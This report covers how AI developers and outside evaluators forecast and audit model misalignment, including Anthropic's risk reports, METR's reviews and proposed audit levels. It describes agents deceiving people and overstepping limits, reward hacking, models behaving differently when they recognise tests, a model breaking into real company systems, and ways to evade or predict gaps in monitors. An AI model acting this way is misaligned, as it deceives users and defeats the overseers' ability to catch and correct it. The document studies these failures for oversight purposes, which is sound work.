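Developers could catch more failures with the same number of conversations by sampling more heavily from subjects where they expect failures. If the failure happened only in conversations about one subject, and that subject made up 1% of traffic, a million conversations on it would contain about ten failures. The developer would then multiply the measured rate by 1% to get the rate for all traffic. Williams and colleagues suggest this kind of sampling as future work. But somebody has to guess which subject to sample, which brings back the problem of dangers that nobody has thought of.

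More data also can't help if it doesn't include the dangerous situation. A ChatGPT user planning a holiday doesn't give the model a chance to switch off a monitoring system or copy its own weights, so a model that would do these things if it had the chance could still behave well in every such conversation.

New abilities cause a similar problem because past conversations show what people asked of an older model. Few people would give a week-long project to a model that loses track after an hour. Once a model can finish such projects, people start to assign them, and the model encounters obstacles and opportunities to misbehave that no earlier conversation contained. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that failed during limited internal use in ways that existing pre-release tests had not captured. OpenAI paused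 access, built new tests from the failures and added monitoring of whole sessions before restoring limited access. Williams and colleagues caution that their results do not cover sudden jumps in what models can do.

Even ordinary use changes over time. In a typical category, the rate of misbehaviour varied more from week to week under one model than between that model and the next, although some of this variation may reflect OpenAI's own adjustments after release. The researchers used a long period of past traffic, and they now think the most recent conversations would have worked better.

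### What outsiders can do with public data

This method works best with private conversations, which only the developer has. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested a substitute called WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 that people agreed to share in return for free use of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The data is old and mostly simple. About two-thirds of the conversations they sampled had at most two user messages, and in 3% the user only said hello.

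Using WildChat worked better than one might expect. For the three GPT-5-series models in the main study, forecasts from 100,000 WildChat conversations were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's own recent data. GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking in the WildChat tests at about the rate seen in real use, although nothing in those conversations from 2023 could have suggested the behavior. But forecasts from WildChat were right about which of two models would do better in a given category only 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

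The results were much worse for the six categories most closely tied to agents, such as misreporting what a tool did, with errors about 37 times as large as in the other categories by one measure. An outside auditor could use WildChat for a rough check on a chatbot, but it would be a poor basis for judging an agent.

Sheahan and Carroll also replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts with 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each reply was misaligned in any way. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for staging high-stakes scenarios such as deception or resistance to oversight, and the two methods ranked those eleven almost identically. Everyday faults may therefore predict how a model behaves when the stakes are high, which would make forecasts from ordinary traffic far more valuable than one would expect given how seldom rare events appear in it.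 Or Petri's overall scores could also mostly reflect everyday faults, in which case the agreement is little evidence about dangerous behaviour. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which explanation is right. They also note that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. The ranking hardly changed when they used a different judge, but that judge was also from OpenAI.

### Dependence on visible reasoning

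Several of the 20 behaviours involve intent, which the grader looks for in the model's written reasoning. For example, a false statement counts as fabrication only if the reasoning indicates that the model knew it was false. Outsiders usually can't see this reasoning. When Williams and colleagues hid it from the grader in the WildChat tests, the average error for misalignment categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. Sheahan and Carroll, who included more models, found that forecasting errors roughly tripled for one category, concealed uncertainty.

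The problem is worse if the grader can read the model's reasoning but the reasoning leaves something out. The grader would then miss the same misbehaviour before and after release, so the forecast would match the measured rate even though both were too low. Step five can't reveal a fault in the grader because it checks the forecast against the same grader's results after release.

Training against the visible reasoning can produce such omissions. Suppose a model takes improper shortcuts on 30 of 100 tasks and mentions every one in its reasoning. If training then penalises the mentions, the model might still take 30 shortcuts but mention only ten. A count based on the mentions would wrongly show that shortcuts had fallen by two-thirds.

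Avoiding such training may not be enough to keep the reasoning informative. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report from AISI's pre-release tests that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. According to 凤凰网科技, recent models can solve harder problems without writing out their working, and are better at leaving things out of it when told to. AISI has no figures on how often they do this in ordinary use, and it still considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning to carry out. If this continued, Deployment Simulation's forecasts of deception would get steadily less reliable. Its forecasts of harassment should hold up, because a grader can recognise harassment from the reply alone.

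According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), published on 3 December, the company uses Deployment Simulation alongside fixed tests for known risks, monitoring during training and internal use, and adversarial auditing. OpenAI acknowledges that each approach has limitations, and its June announcement described those of fixed tests and Deployment Simulation. Fixed tests can target a severe danger however rarely it arises, but they cover only the dangers that somebody anticipated, and models may recognise the tests. Deployment Simulation avoids much of this but is unlikely to find failures too rare to appear in the sample, so OpenAI still depends on testers to look for them.

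## Published risk reports: Anthropic's case and METR's reviews

To judge how dangerous its models are, a developer has to weigh its tests, forecasts and monitoring records together. In a risk report, it publishes its reasoning so that outsiders can dispute it. Anthropic released its first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, in October 2025, covering misalignment in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) described the pilot as practice for duties that the company's safety policy might later impose. They rated the risk that the models' own actions would contribute to a catastrophe "very low, but not fully negligible".

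Ten months later, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment risk to "low" in a 186-page report that also covered automated research and chemical and biological weapons. METR reviewed parts of this series five times and never disputed that the risk was low or very low, but its reasons for agreeing often differed from Anthropic's.

### The pilot report

Anthropic claimed that Opus 4 was unreliable on long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations. Anthropic then applied these three general claims to nine routes to catastrophe, such as Opus 4 planting a flaw in the company's code for a later model to exploit.

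METR saw the full text, an internal review by Anthropic's Stress-Testing Team and samples of data from alignment tests. It also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that nobody had trained the model to conceal an ability and that METR's access was good enough to match the company's own best elicitation. Anthropic's answers remain private. METR wanted to check them by interviewing employees who had not seen the answers, but it had completed only one interview when it published. That employee's account showed no substantial inconsistencies with the answers.

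The list exposed a mistake. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's visible reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. This mattered because the second claim depended on the assumption that a model with bad intentions would have to write them down, and such pressure can teach a model not to do so.

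METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) further argued that Opus 4 might keep quiet about a misaligned goal by habit, without ever reasoning out a plan to conceal it. The model might also recognise tests without reasoning about them, so the review considered a lack of suspicious reasoning during an alignment test to be weaker evidence than Anthropic did.

The two organisations also disagreed about cheating. Anthropic had trained the model against the cheating it caught, which could have taught the model to hide its cheating better. Anthropic's main evidence against this was that mentions of cheating in the model's reasoning had fallen at the same rate as cheating in its code. If the model had been learning to hide its cheating, Anthropic would have expected the mentions to fall faster. METR saw no reason to expect this. Anthropic's auditors had also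 found flaws that researchers had deliberately trained into models, but METR was unimpressed because those flaws were broad and easy to trigger.

An earlier version of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The final version listed three significant issues and nine minor ones, some of them new. METR agreed that the risk was very low, partly because of experience with earlier models and because Opus 4's abilities were so limited.

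The public version of Anthropic (2025) omits passages that might help people misuse a model or that are commercially sensitive. METR compared it with the full version and found the cuts small and reasonable. The omitted passages covered matters such as how Anthropic filtered its training data. A nondisclosure agreement also gave Anthropic the right to review METR's text before publication, but Anthropic changed nothing.

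### Two reports in February 2026

Anthropic wrote the next report, on Claude Opus 4.6, this time to comply with its safety policy. METR (2026) received a version that included five passages missing from the public one. METR's later *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that METR had also seen a draft of an internal review and received answers to more than two dozen questions.

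In March, METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It mainly questioned whether Anthropic's alignment assessment was sensitive enough, because Opus 4.6 might have recognised the tests. METR knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and suspected there was more. It said it was more confident because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

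Weeks of uneventful use are evidence of safety, but a developer doesn't have that evidence when it decides whether to release a model. METR's agreement in March therefore gives little support to the claim that Anthropic's report alone would have justified the release. Use can also seem uneventful because nobody has noticed an incident. In January, an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into a real company's systems during a test, and Anthropic did not discover this until August.

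Anthropic's first broad Risk Report also came out in February. Anthropic redacted one appendix completely, including its title. METR reviewed the section on automated research, in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research in any field. METR had no specific redactions to assess in this case. In May, it judged that the section did not adequately support its conclusion.

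Much of Anthropic's evidence was a survey of its own staff about what the model could do. METR objected that the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the framing was poor. It also said that METR's own research had shown that people's answers to such questions tend to be badly calibrated. Anthropic had also counted missing answers as negative ones. Its argument dealt with full automation, although AI could speed up research to a dangerous degree long before it replaced the researchers.

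METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests had since indicated that Opus 4.6 could not do this work, and because nobody had reported the model automating a field. It then reviewed the section again with the changes it expected Anthropic to publish.

### The August argument about misalignment

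In April, Anthropic described Mythos Preview as its best-aligned release so far but reported that it sometimes took concerning actions. The August report covered two stronger models, Mythos 5 and "Model 2", as they stood on 15 July. Model 2 was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and available only to Anthropic's staff, who used it heavily. Anthropic told Axios that it trains many exploratory versions it does not intend to release (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026).

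The misalignment section takes the form of eight claims. Anthropic divides the risk it covers into three parts: misalignment it already knows about, unknown misalignment that would appear across a wide range of situations, and unknown misalignment that would appear only in certain contexts. It estimates each part as a product:

risk = P × H × U

Here P is the probability that this kind of misalignment exists, H is the expected harm from it if nobody intervened, and U is the fraction of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. The report rates most of these quantities in words, such as "unlikely" or "low", instead of numbers.

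| Claim | Main evidence | Could a model that recognises tests undermine it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities | Poor results when models try to reason without writing, disguise their actions or misbehave selectively | Yes, by failing on purpose |
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Misbehaviour seen so far, which mostly served users' tasks | Partly, though some of the evidence comes from real use |
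| 3. Unknown severe misalignment across many situations is very unlikely | Earlier models, deliberately misaligned models, a review of training, and alignment tests | Yes, for the alignment tests |
| 4. Expected harm from unknown severe misalignment in certain contexts is low | Weaker versions of the evidence for claim 3, and limited ability to carry out a complex plan | Yes, especially if the context is real use |
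| 5. Safeguards would probably prevent catastrophe from the kinds in claims 2 and 4 | Monitoring of internal use | Less directly, but a model might predict what monitors skip |
| 6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent catastrophe from the kind in claim 3 | Largely the same safeguards | Yes, because they would already have missed it |
| 7. The threat model is sufficient | Experts' judgement that eight routes cover the main dangers | No |
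| 8. Risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low | The difficulty of hiding a planted flaw, and a lack of motive | Only if checks for planted flaws use such tests |

Anthropic uses "covert abilities" to mean a model's capacity to deliberately undermine the company's oversight. The first claim sets an upper bound on these abilities. A test in which a model fails to hide its reasoning doesn't prove that bound, because the model may be failing on purpose. Mowshowitz, the blogger who had complained about Anthropic's verdicts on biological weapons, thought the claim was probably true for now but doubted that the evidence for it was strong. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he was somewhat reassured by readings of the models' internal activity, which don't depend on the models' cooperation.

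The second claim relies less on tests, because Anthropic has seen a lot of misbehaviour in ordinary work and judged it overeager. But the report came out before Anthropic had examined the records of Mythos 5's attack on real people during AISI's hacking test. Those records were probably the most important evidence then available about the model.

The third claim has the most varied support. Anthropic argues that earlier models trained in similar ways showed no severe misalignment, and that models it had deliberately trained to be misaligned were easy to catch. It also looked for parts of the training process that could have produced misalignment, for instance by having a Claude model check which training tasks rewarded seeking power. It argues that evaluation awareness only partly weakens its alignment tests. Mowshowitz accepted the claim, reasoning that misalignment so widespread would probably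 have come to light, but expected a dangerously misaligned model to be much better than others at defeating the tests.

One of Anthropic's experiments supports that worry. Researchers trained an early snapshot of Opus 4.8 to pursue high scores by any means. It cheated frequently on coding tasks that could not be solved honestly. When the instructions described the same tasks as a test for cheating, it cheated significantly less, often reasoning that the test required restraint. Before this training, the description had hardly affected the snapshot's behaviour. In situations with no score or grader, the trained model still seemed well aligned.

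This matters most for the fourth claim. Researchers had built a serious flaw into the model, and it was hard to see in some settings and less pronounced in a test whose purpose was stated. Anthropic is less confident in the fourth claim than in the third, and lists harder-to-find forms of such misalignment among the report's limitations. Anthropic's remaining argument is that a model would have to do many things right to cause a catastrophe and isn't yet capable enough.

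### Whether monitoring would catch it

The fifth claim depends on a chain of four steps. A model would have to attempt something harmful repeatedly, and some of the attempts would have to occur where Anthropic is monitoring. The monitors would have to detect at least one, and staff would then have to stop the rest.

A mediocre monitor is much more likely to catch an agent that makes repeated harmful attempts. Suppose monitors examine a random quarter of an agent's actions and recognise half of the harmful ones they see. Each harmful attempt has a 12.5% chance of being caught. If the chances are independent, an agent that tries 20 times has about a 93% chance of being caught at least once. But if the agent needs to succeed only once, a single attempt has an 87.5% chance of going unnoticed. If it can tell which actions won't be examined, it can use those for as many attempts as it likes without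 being caught.

In Anthropic's real system, one Claude model reads replies and written reasoning from most internal users, with full coverage of the most common agent software. Another also reads the prompts, for a quarter of the coding steps in which an agent might do something consequential. A second stage filters the alarms, and researchers read about 50 of the remaining ones each week. According to Mowshowitz, the filter cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also discarded most of the true alarms.

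Anthropic concedes in the report that a sufficiently aware model could predict some of the gaps in coverage, and that there are simple ways to disable the monitoring. It asked Mythos 5 and Model 2 to guess the system's most important weaknesses, and neither named these. That is modest evidence that the models don't know about them, though a model that planned to exploit a weakness would also have good reason not to name it.

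Mowshowitz rejected the sixth claim. He argued that if misalignment appeared across many situations without Anthropic knowing, monitoring would already have failed, so it made little sense to count on monitoring to limit the damage. Anthropic claims only that mitigation is "somewhat likely" in this case, and relies mainly on the third claim's conclusion that the case is very unlikely.

The seventh claim is hard to test. The eight routes are those from the pilot report, except for leaks that sabotage the developer. Anthropic argues that it has thought carefully about what else could go wrong. Mowshowitz answered that having a defence against each listed danger is weak evidence about unlisted ones. The report's definition of misalignment also excludes honest mistakes and careless work, although an agent could do serious damage while pursuing an ordinary goal.

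### How doubt about one claim spreads

Anthropic acknowledges that several other claims would fail if models had strong covert abilities. Such a model could have passed the alignment tests, which would raise P, and could also evade the monitors, which would raise U. Because P and U would rise together, the combined risk is greater than it seems when each doubt is considered separately.

Some invented numbers show the size of the effect. Without covert abilities, let the chance of severe misalignment be 5% and let safeguards fail to prevent 10% of the harm, so that the expected loss is 0.5% of the full harm. With covert abilities, let the figures be 30% and 80%, for an expected loss of 24%. If there is a 10% chance that the model has covert abilities, the overall figure is

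0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 24% = 2.85%

Averaging each factor first would give a 7.5% chance of misalignment and a 17% chance that the safeguards fail. Multiplying these gives about 1.3%, less than half the correct figure. About five-sixths of the risk in this example comes from the unlikely case in which the first claim is false, so the conclusion is far more sensitive to that claim than its place as one of eight suggests.

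The original "very low" rating for overall risk also conflicts with Anthropic's eighth claim, which rates the risk from engineered misalignment "low", since a total can't be smaller than one of its parts. Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" overall but chose "low" because of greater uncertainty, citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Mowshowitz was inclined to say "medium". The report doesn't define these ratings precisely enough for evidence to show which is right.

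### METR's October review

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict on this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither and asked only for minor changes. These terms were set before Anthropic decided to offer some outside evaluators access similar to its employees'.

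The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low. They attributed the low risk mostly to the models' limited abilities, and less to safeguards or alignment training. They described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

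So METR and Anthropic agreed on the rating but not on why it was correct, which matters for the next model. If good alignment kept the risk low, a more capable model trained in the same way might be equally safe, but a rating that depends on limited ability no longer holds once that ability improves. The rating can still be sound today, because a model far too weak to carry out a long, covert plan doesn't pose that danger, even if nobody knows exactly how weak it is. But the margin shrinks with each release, and Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 seven weeks before the review appeared.

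### Errors found and errors missed

METR's reviews improved the reports. Its questions revealed the training pressure on visible reasoning, its objections led Anthropic to revise the pilot report, and it caught the miscounted survey answer. By August, Anthropic was also using a less subjective measure of automated research, the share of problems from its own past work that a model could diagnose. Model 2 diagnosed 62.8%. Anthropic thinks 85% would indicate that a model could fully substitute for its research staff.

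Preparing evidence for outsiders can expose errors too. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of hacking tests in which Claude might have had internet access by mistake, and found three break-ins at real organisations. While assembling records for METR in August, it found a set that the search had missed, which included a fourth break-in, by Opus 4.6 in January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This supports the case for disclosure but raises doubts about the fifth claim. As Mowshowitz pointed out, Anthropic had not noticed the first three break-ins until events at OpenAI prompted it to look.

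The August report also revealed that the filters meant to stop Claude from helping to make biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026, a failure described in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In February, while the filters were off for these conversations, Anthropic had rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low". It retroactively changed that rating to "low", which *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary, called a "quiet retroactive downgrade". The February rating was an honest statement of what Anthropic believed, but publishing it could not correct the mistake because neither the company nor its readers knew the filters were off.

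Finding a problem doesn't prevent it from recurring either. After the pilot report, METR recommended that Anthropic avoid unnecessary training pressure on visible reasoning, and it was encouraged by the company's plans to do so. In August 2026, Anthropic again disclosed that training had exposed models' reasoning to grading. It also disclosed that agents with access to sensitive resources had run without monitoring.

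Anthropic did not have to reveal most of this, and Mowshowitz was grateful for the reports after at first doubting their value. But the arguments were weaker than expected, which left Mowshowitz slightly less confident that the risk was low. A rating alone could not have had that effect, because it would have given readers no reasoning to criticize.

### What readers cannot check

Readers see the evidence that a company selects. In the pilot, this seemed to matter little, because METR had read the missing passages and found they made no troubling difference. It mattered more in October 2026, when the withheld examples changed METR's view of the monitoring. A member of the public who read the August report carefully would have thought too highly of that safeguard and had no way to know it.

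Deeper access has made the problem more visible but has not solved it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on extensive private data, and METR could state its main conclusions freely. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious reason, because publishing better research methods could itself increase risk. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it used a table to describe the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss.

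Such a table shows readers how much they are taking on trust, but they can't use it to repeat METR's reasoning. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and the choice among them matters. A companion document, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

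Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in the company's governance, may request an outside review of an entire risk report, but it did not request one for the August report. METR's separate reviews covered misalignment and automated research, so the biology section had no comparable check from METR.

### How other developers compare

Other leading developers publish test results and safety policies, and OpenAI has published its methods for measuring alignment, but few documents set out an argument about overall risk in as much detail as Anthropic's. For a month from mid-February 2026, METR ran a pilot assessment covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* considers the risk that AI agents inside these companies might start operating outside their developers' control. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise,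 the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

An outside report on four companies makes them easier to compare and doesn't leave each company to frame its own case, but it depends on what each one agrees to share. A company that publishes its own report commits itself to specific claims, which critics can later compare with events, as they did with Anthropic's February rating for biology.

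Existing ways of grading developers mostly assess their promises and procedures or how they report individual tests. Stelling and colleagues assessed promises and procedures when they graded companies' safety frameworks. STREAM, a standard that McCaslin and colleagues proposed in 2025, covers the reporting of individual tests, starting with chemistry and biology. Developers who follow it explain what a test measures, how they ran it and how the results informed their decisions.

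Such a standard would make some of the faults METR found easier to spot. If a report has to state how many people answered each survey question, it is hard to count a missing answer as a "no". But a developer could describe every test perfectly and still draw too strong a conclusion from the results. METR's most important objections were about such conclusions, such as whether a model that seems bad at hiding its reasoning really is.

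## Auditors inside the company

Auditors who can question staff, read internal records and test unreleased models can look for problems themselves, while reviewers who work from a company's own report depend on the company to notice problems and write them down. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed a system of such audits for the leading developers. Several of its 48 authors worked for METR or Apollo Research, which would be obvious candidates to carry out the audits.

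### What an audit would cover

Under the proposal, an auditor would verify a company's claims about safety and security, and evaluate its systems and practices against the company's own policies, the law and industry best practice. Suppose a company states that it monitors half of the agents its staff use. The auditor might confirm the figure from the company's logs, but the company would still fail the evaluation if its policy required it to monitor all of them.

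The audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft of or tampering with models and data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. They would examine the whole company, because a good result for one part can mislead people about the rest. A company might put strong filters on its main product while its staff use a riskier research model with wider permissions. For example, an auditor who tested only Anthropic's public service would have missed the gap in its bioweapon filters for contractors.

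Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to state the conditions each finding depends on, such as the model version and the safety settings, and to treat the finding as expired when those change. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should assume the worst, as auditors in other fields already do.

### Four levels of assurance

Since audits differ in depth, the proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves. Each level includes the access granted at the levels below it.

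| Level | Time | Main access | What an auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Usually a few weeks | Several versions of a model, with filters on or off; visible reasoning; a few internal documents | Abilities that need sophisticated elicitation; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | At least months | The probabilities behind a model's words; samples of logs; records of incidents and decisions; staff interviews | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
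| AAL-3, high | Several years | The internals of every model; continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Training data; tamper-evident records; surprise inspections; tests of the hardware | New methods of evasion; sabotaged chips |

At AAL-1, the auditor largely takes the company's word. METR's ten business days with Mythos 5.1 roughly fit this level. At AAL-2, the auditor gathers direct evidence, for instance by repeating some of the company's tests, but still assumes the company isn't actively lying. At AAL-4, the auditor assumes the company might be actively lying. Brundage and colleagues had arms control in mind, and thought governments might one day need this level to check an agreement between the United States and China.

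They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They very roughly estimated the cost at $300,000 to $600,000 for an audit at AAL-1, $1 million or more at AAL-2, and several million dollars a year at the top two levels. In January 2026, they thought AAL-2 would be achievable by mid-year with some investment. AAL-3 looked very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible, though both might become possible in 2027 if serious work began soon.

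Much of the missing technology is for compute accounting, or tracking what a company's chips have been doing. Suppose the chips could have done 100 units of work in three months, and the company's records of training and customer use add up to 70. The other 30 units might be idle time, or some of them might have gone to a model that the auditors have never seen. To find out, auditors need records that the company can't forge, and nobody has yet built a system that produces such records at this scale.

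Such records would prove what a company had trained but not what the resulting model could do, so even an AAL-4 auditor would face the elicitation gap. The higher levels mainly protect against a dishonest or careless company, but an honest company can also miss a dangerous ability.

### An experiment on what access buys

Anthropic has tested how much deeper access helps with one such problem. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a secret aim and gave four teams three days to discover it. The aim was to exploit the reward model, the software that scores a model's answers during training. The researchers trained their model on documents describing 52 invented quirks of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, and also trained it not to reveal its aim when asked.

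Three teams could study the model's weights and training data, and all three worked out the aim. They searched the data, probed the model's behaviour and used tools that break its internal activity into recognisable concepts. The fourth team, which could only prompt the model and read its answers, failed to work out the aim.

The result supports the case for deep access, but the experiment had only four teams. The three winners had both the weights and the training data, so their success doesn't show which of the two an auditor needs more. This matters in practice because Brundage and colleagues list access to training data only at AAL-4. The training data may also have made the task unusually easy, since it contained documents that described the quirks in plain words. If a model developed a bad goal by accident, its training data would contain no such documents.

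The teams also knew there was something to find. A real auditor has to decide whether a model has a hidden aim at all, and may flag a harmless one, as the blue team did in the UK AI Security Institute's sandbagging experiment. Marks and colleagues showed that people with enough access can explain a problem they already suspect, which is easier than establishing that a model has no problem.

### METR's assessment of four companies

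METR's pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026 came closer to an audit of whole companies. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including its raw visible reasoning. The companies also supplied private information about how their staff used AI, how they monitored that use and how fast their models were improving. METR then wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided which non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report.

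METR examined whether a company's own agents could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity, and summarised its findings in its *Progress Report* (2026).

METR assessed the agents' means using six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges, including one to hack METR's own infrastructure, and the companies' accounts of how they used agents. When progress was easy to check, agents completed software projects that would take experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent. In assessing motive, METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the work or appear to have finished it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term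 power. It gave little weight to propensity benchmarks.

To assess opportunity, METR relied partly on a separate exercise in which one of its researchers spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a misaligned agent. The researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. But nobody was monitoring the researcher's notes, and METR thinks monitors that could read them would have caught the plan almost immediately. METR concluded that current models would find the same attack very difficult because they have to write out their reasoning on hard tasks.

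METR judged that agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation or keep one going if the company seriously tried to shut it down. METR had stronger evidence for these limits than failed tests alone, because the companies had shared information about their models' architecture. From this, METR determined that none of the models could carry out a long chain of reasoning without writing it down. Outside testing could not have established this as directly.

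The support may not last. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months, and the AI Security Institute has since found that newer models can solve harder problems without visible reasoning.

The terms of the exercise also limited what readers could conclude from it. Any company could withdraw without public notice until it approved the release of its information, so readers can't tell whether another company began the process and left. Companies could redact or anonymise private facts, and METR mentioned that it had left something out only when it thought the omission highly relevant to its conclusions. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It stood by its findings but wrote that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust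 accountability".

### Six evaluators at Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The company announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun work. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the purpose is to bring evaluators' understanding of a company's systems closer to the company's own.

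*アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news report, describes how six METR employees work inside Anthropic. They have company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment staff. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues who work on alignment. The rest of METR is not involved in the team's work.

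Anthropic withholds from evaluators customer data, legally privileged material and, normally, the architecture of its models. It reasons that evaluators also work with its competitors, that a leak of the architecture would be damaging, and that the information seldom matters for judging risk. It can make exceptions, and may need to, because METR's upper bound on rogue deployments in the spring relied partly on what companies had told it about architecture.

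Anthropic can't stop METR from publishing, whereas it could have vetoed the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues. It can still require redactions in categories set in advance, and it makes the final decision on what belongs in them. METR may state publicly what access it had and whether it thinks the redactions were justified. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access, and those on the lowest of its three tiers need its approval to publish.

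METR's first assessment under the new arrangement, published on 5 November, found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI, though with substantial uncertainty.

Access also helped METR check Anthropic's wording. In August, the company had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement was accurate but misleading. Correcting it required only the private report, so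 evaluators outside the company could have done the same if they had been given that report.

### Evaluators and dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September to match Anthropic's offer. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies models' internal activity. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but argued that the access fell short of Altman's promise, because each evaluator gets only what its assessment requires. METR, for example, will first look for misbehaviour in one large training run, though it can set its own priorities within that run.

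Apollo Research has six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will assess four claims:

1. Training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions.
2. Strong tests and simulated attacks do not bring out such subversion.
3. Models have not attempted it in internal use.
4. Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

These are more specific than a rating such as "low", and access to training records should greatly help with the first. The second still depends on how good the tests are. OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential evidence, but it can't ask for them because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

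Conversations with staff were already a sensitive subject. In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, but did not detail what the three had done.

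The researchers accused the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said he was told he had been dismissed for the way he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face. He said that talking to METR was his job. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, Balesni had been working with other companies to ensure that AI can still be monitored, and had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. The three feared that the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement inside OpenAI, and urged the company to keep its promise to admit outside evaluators.

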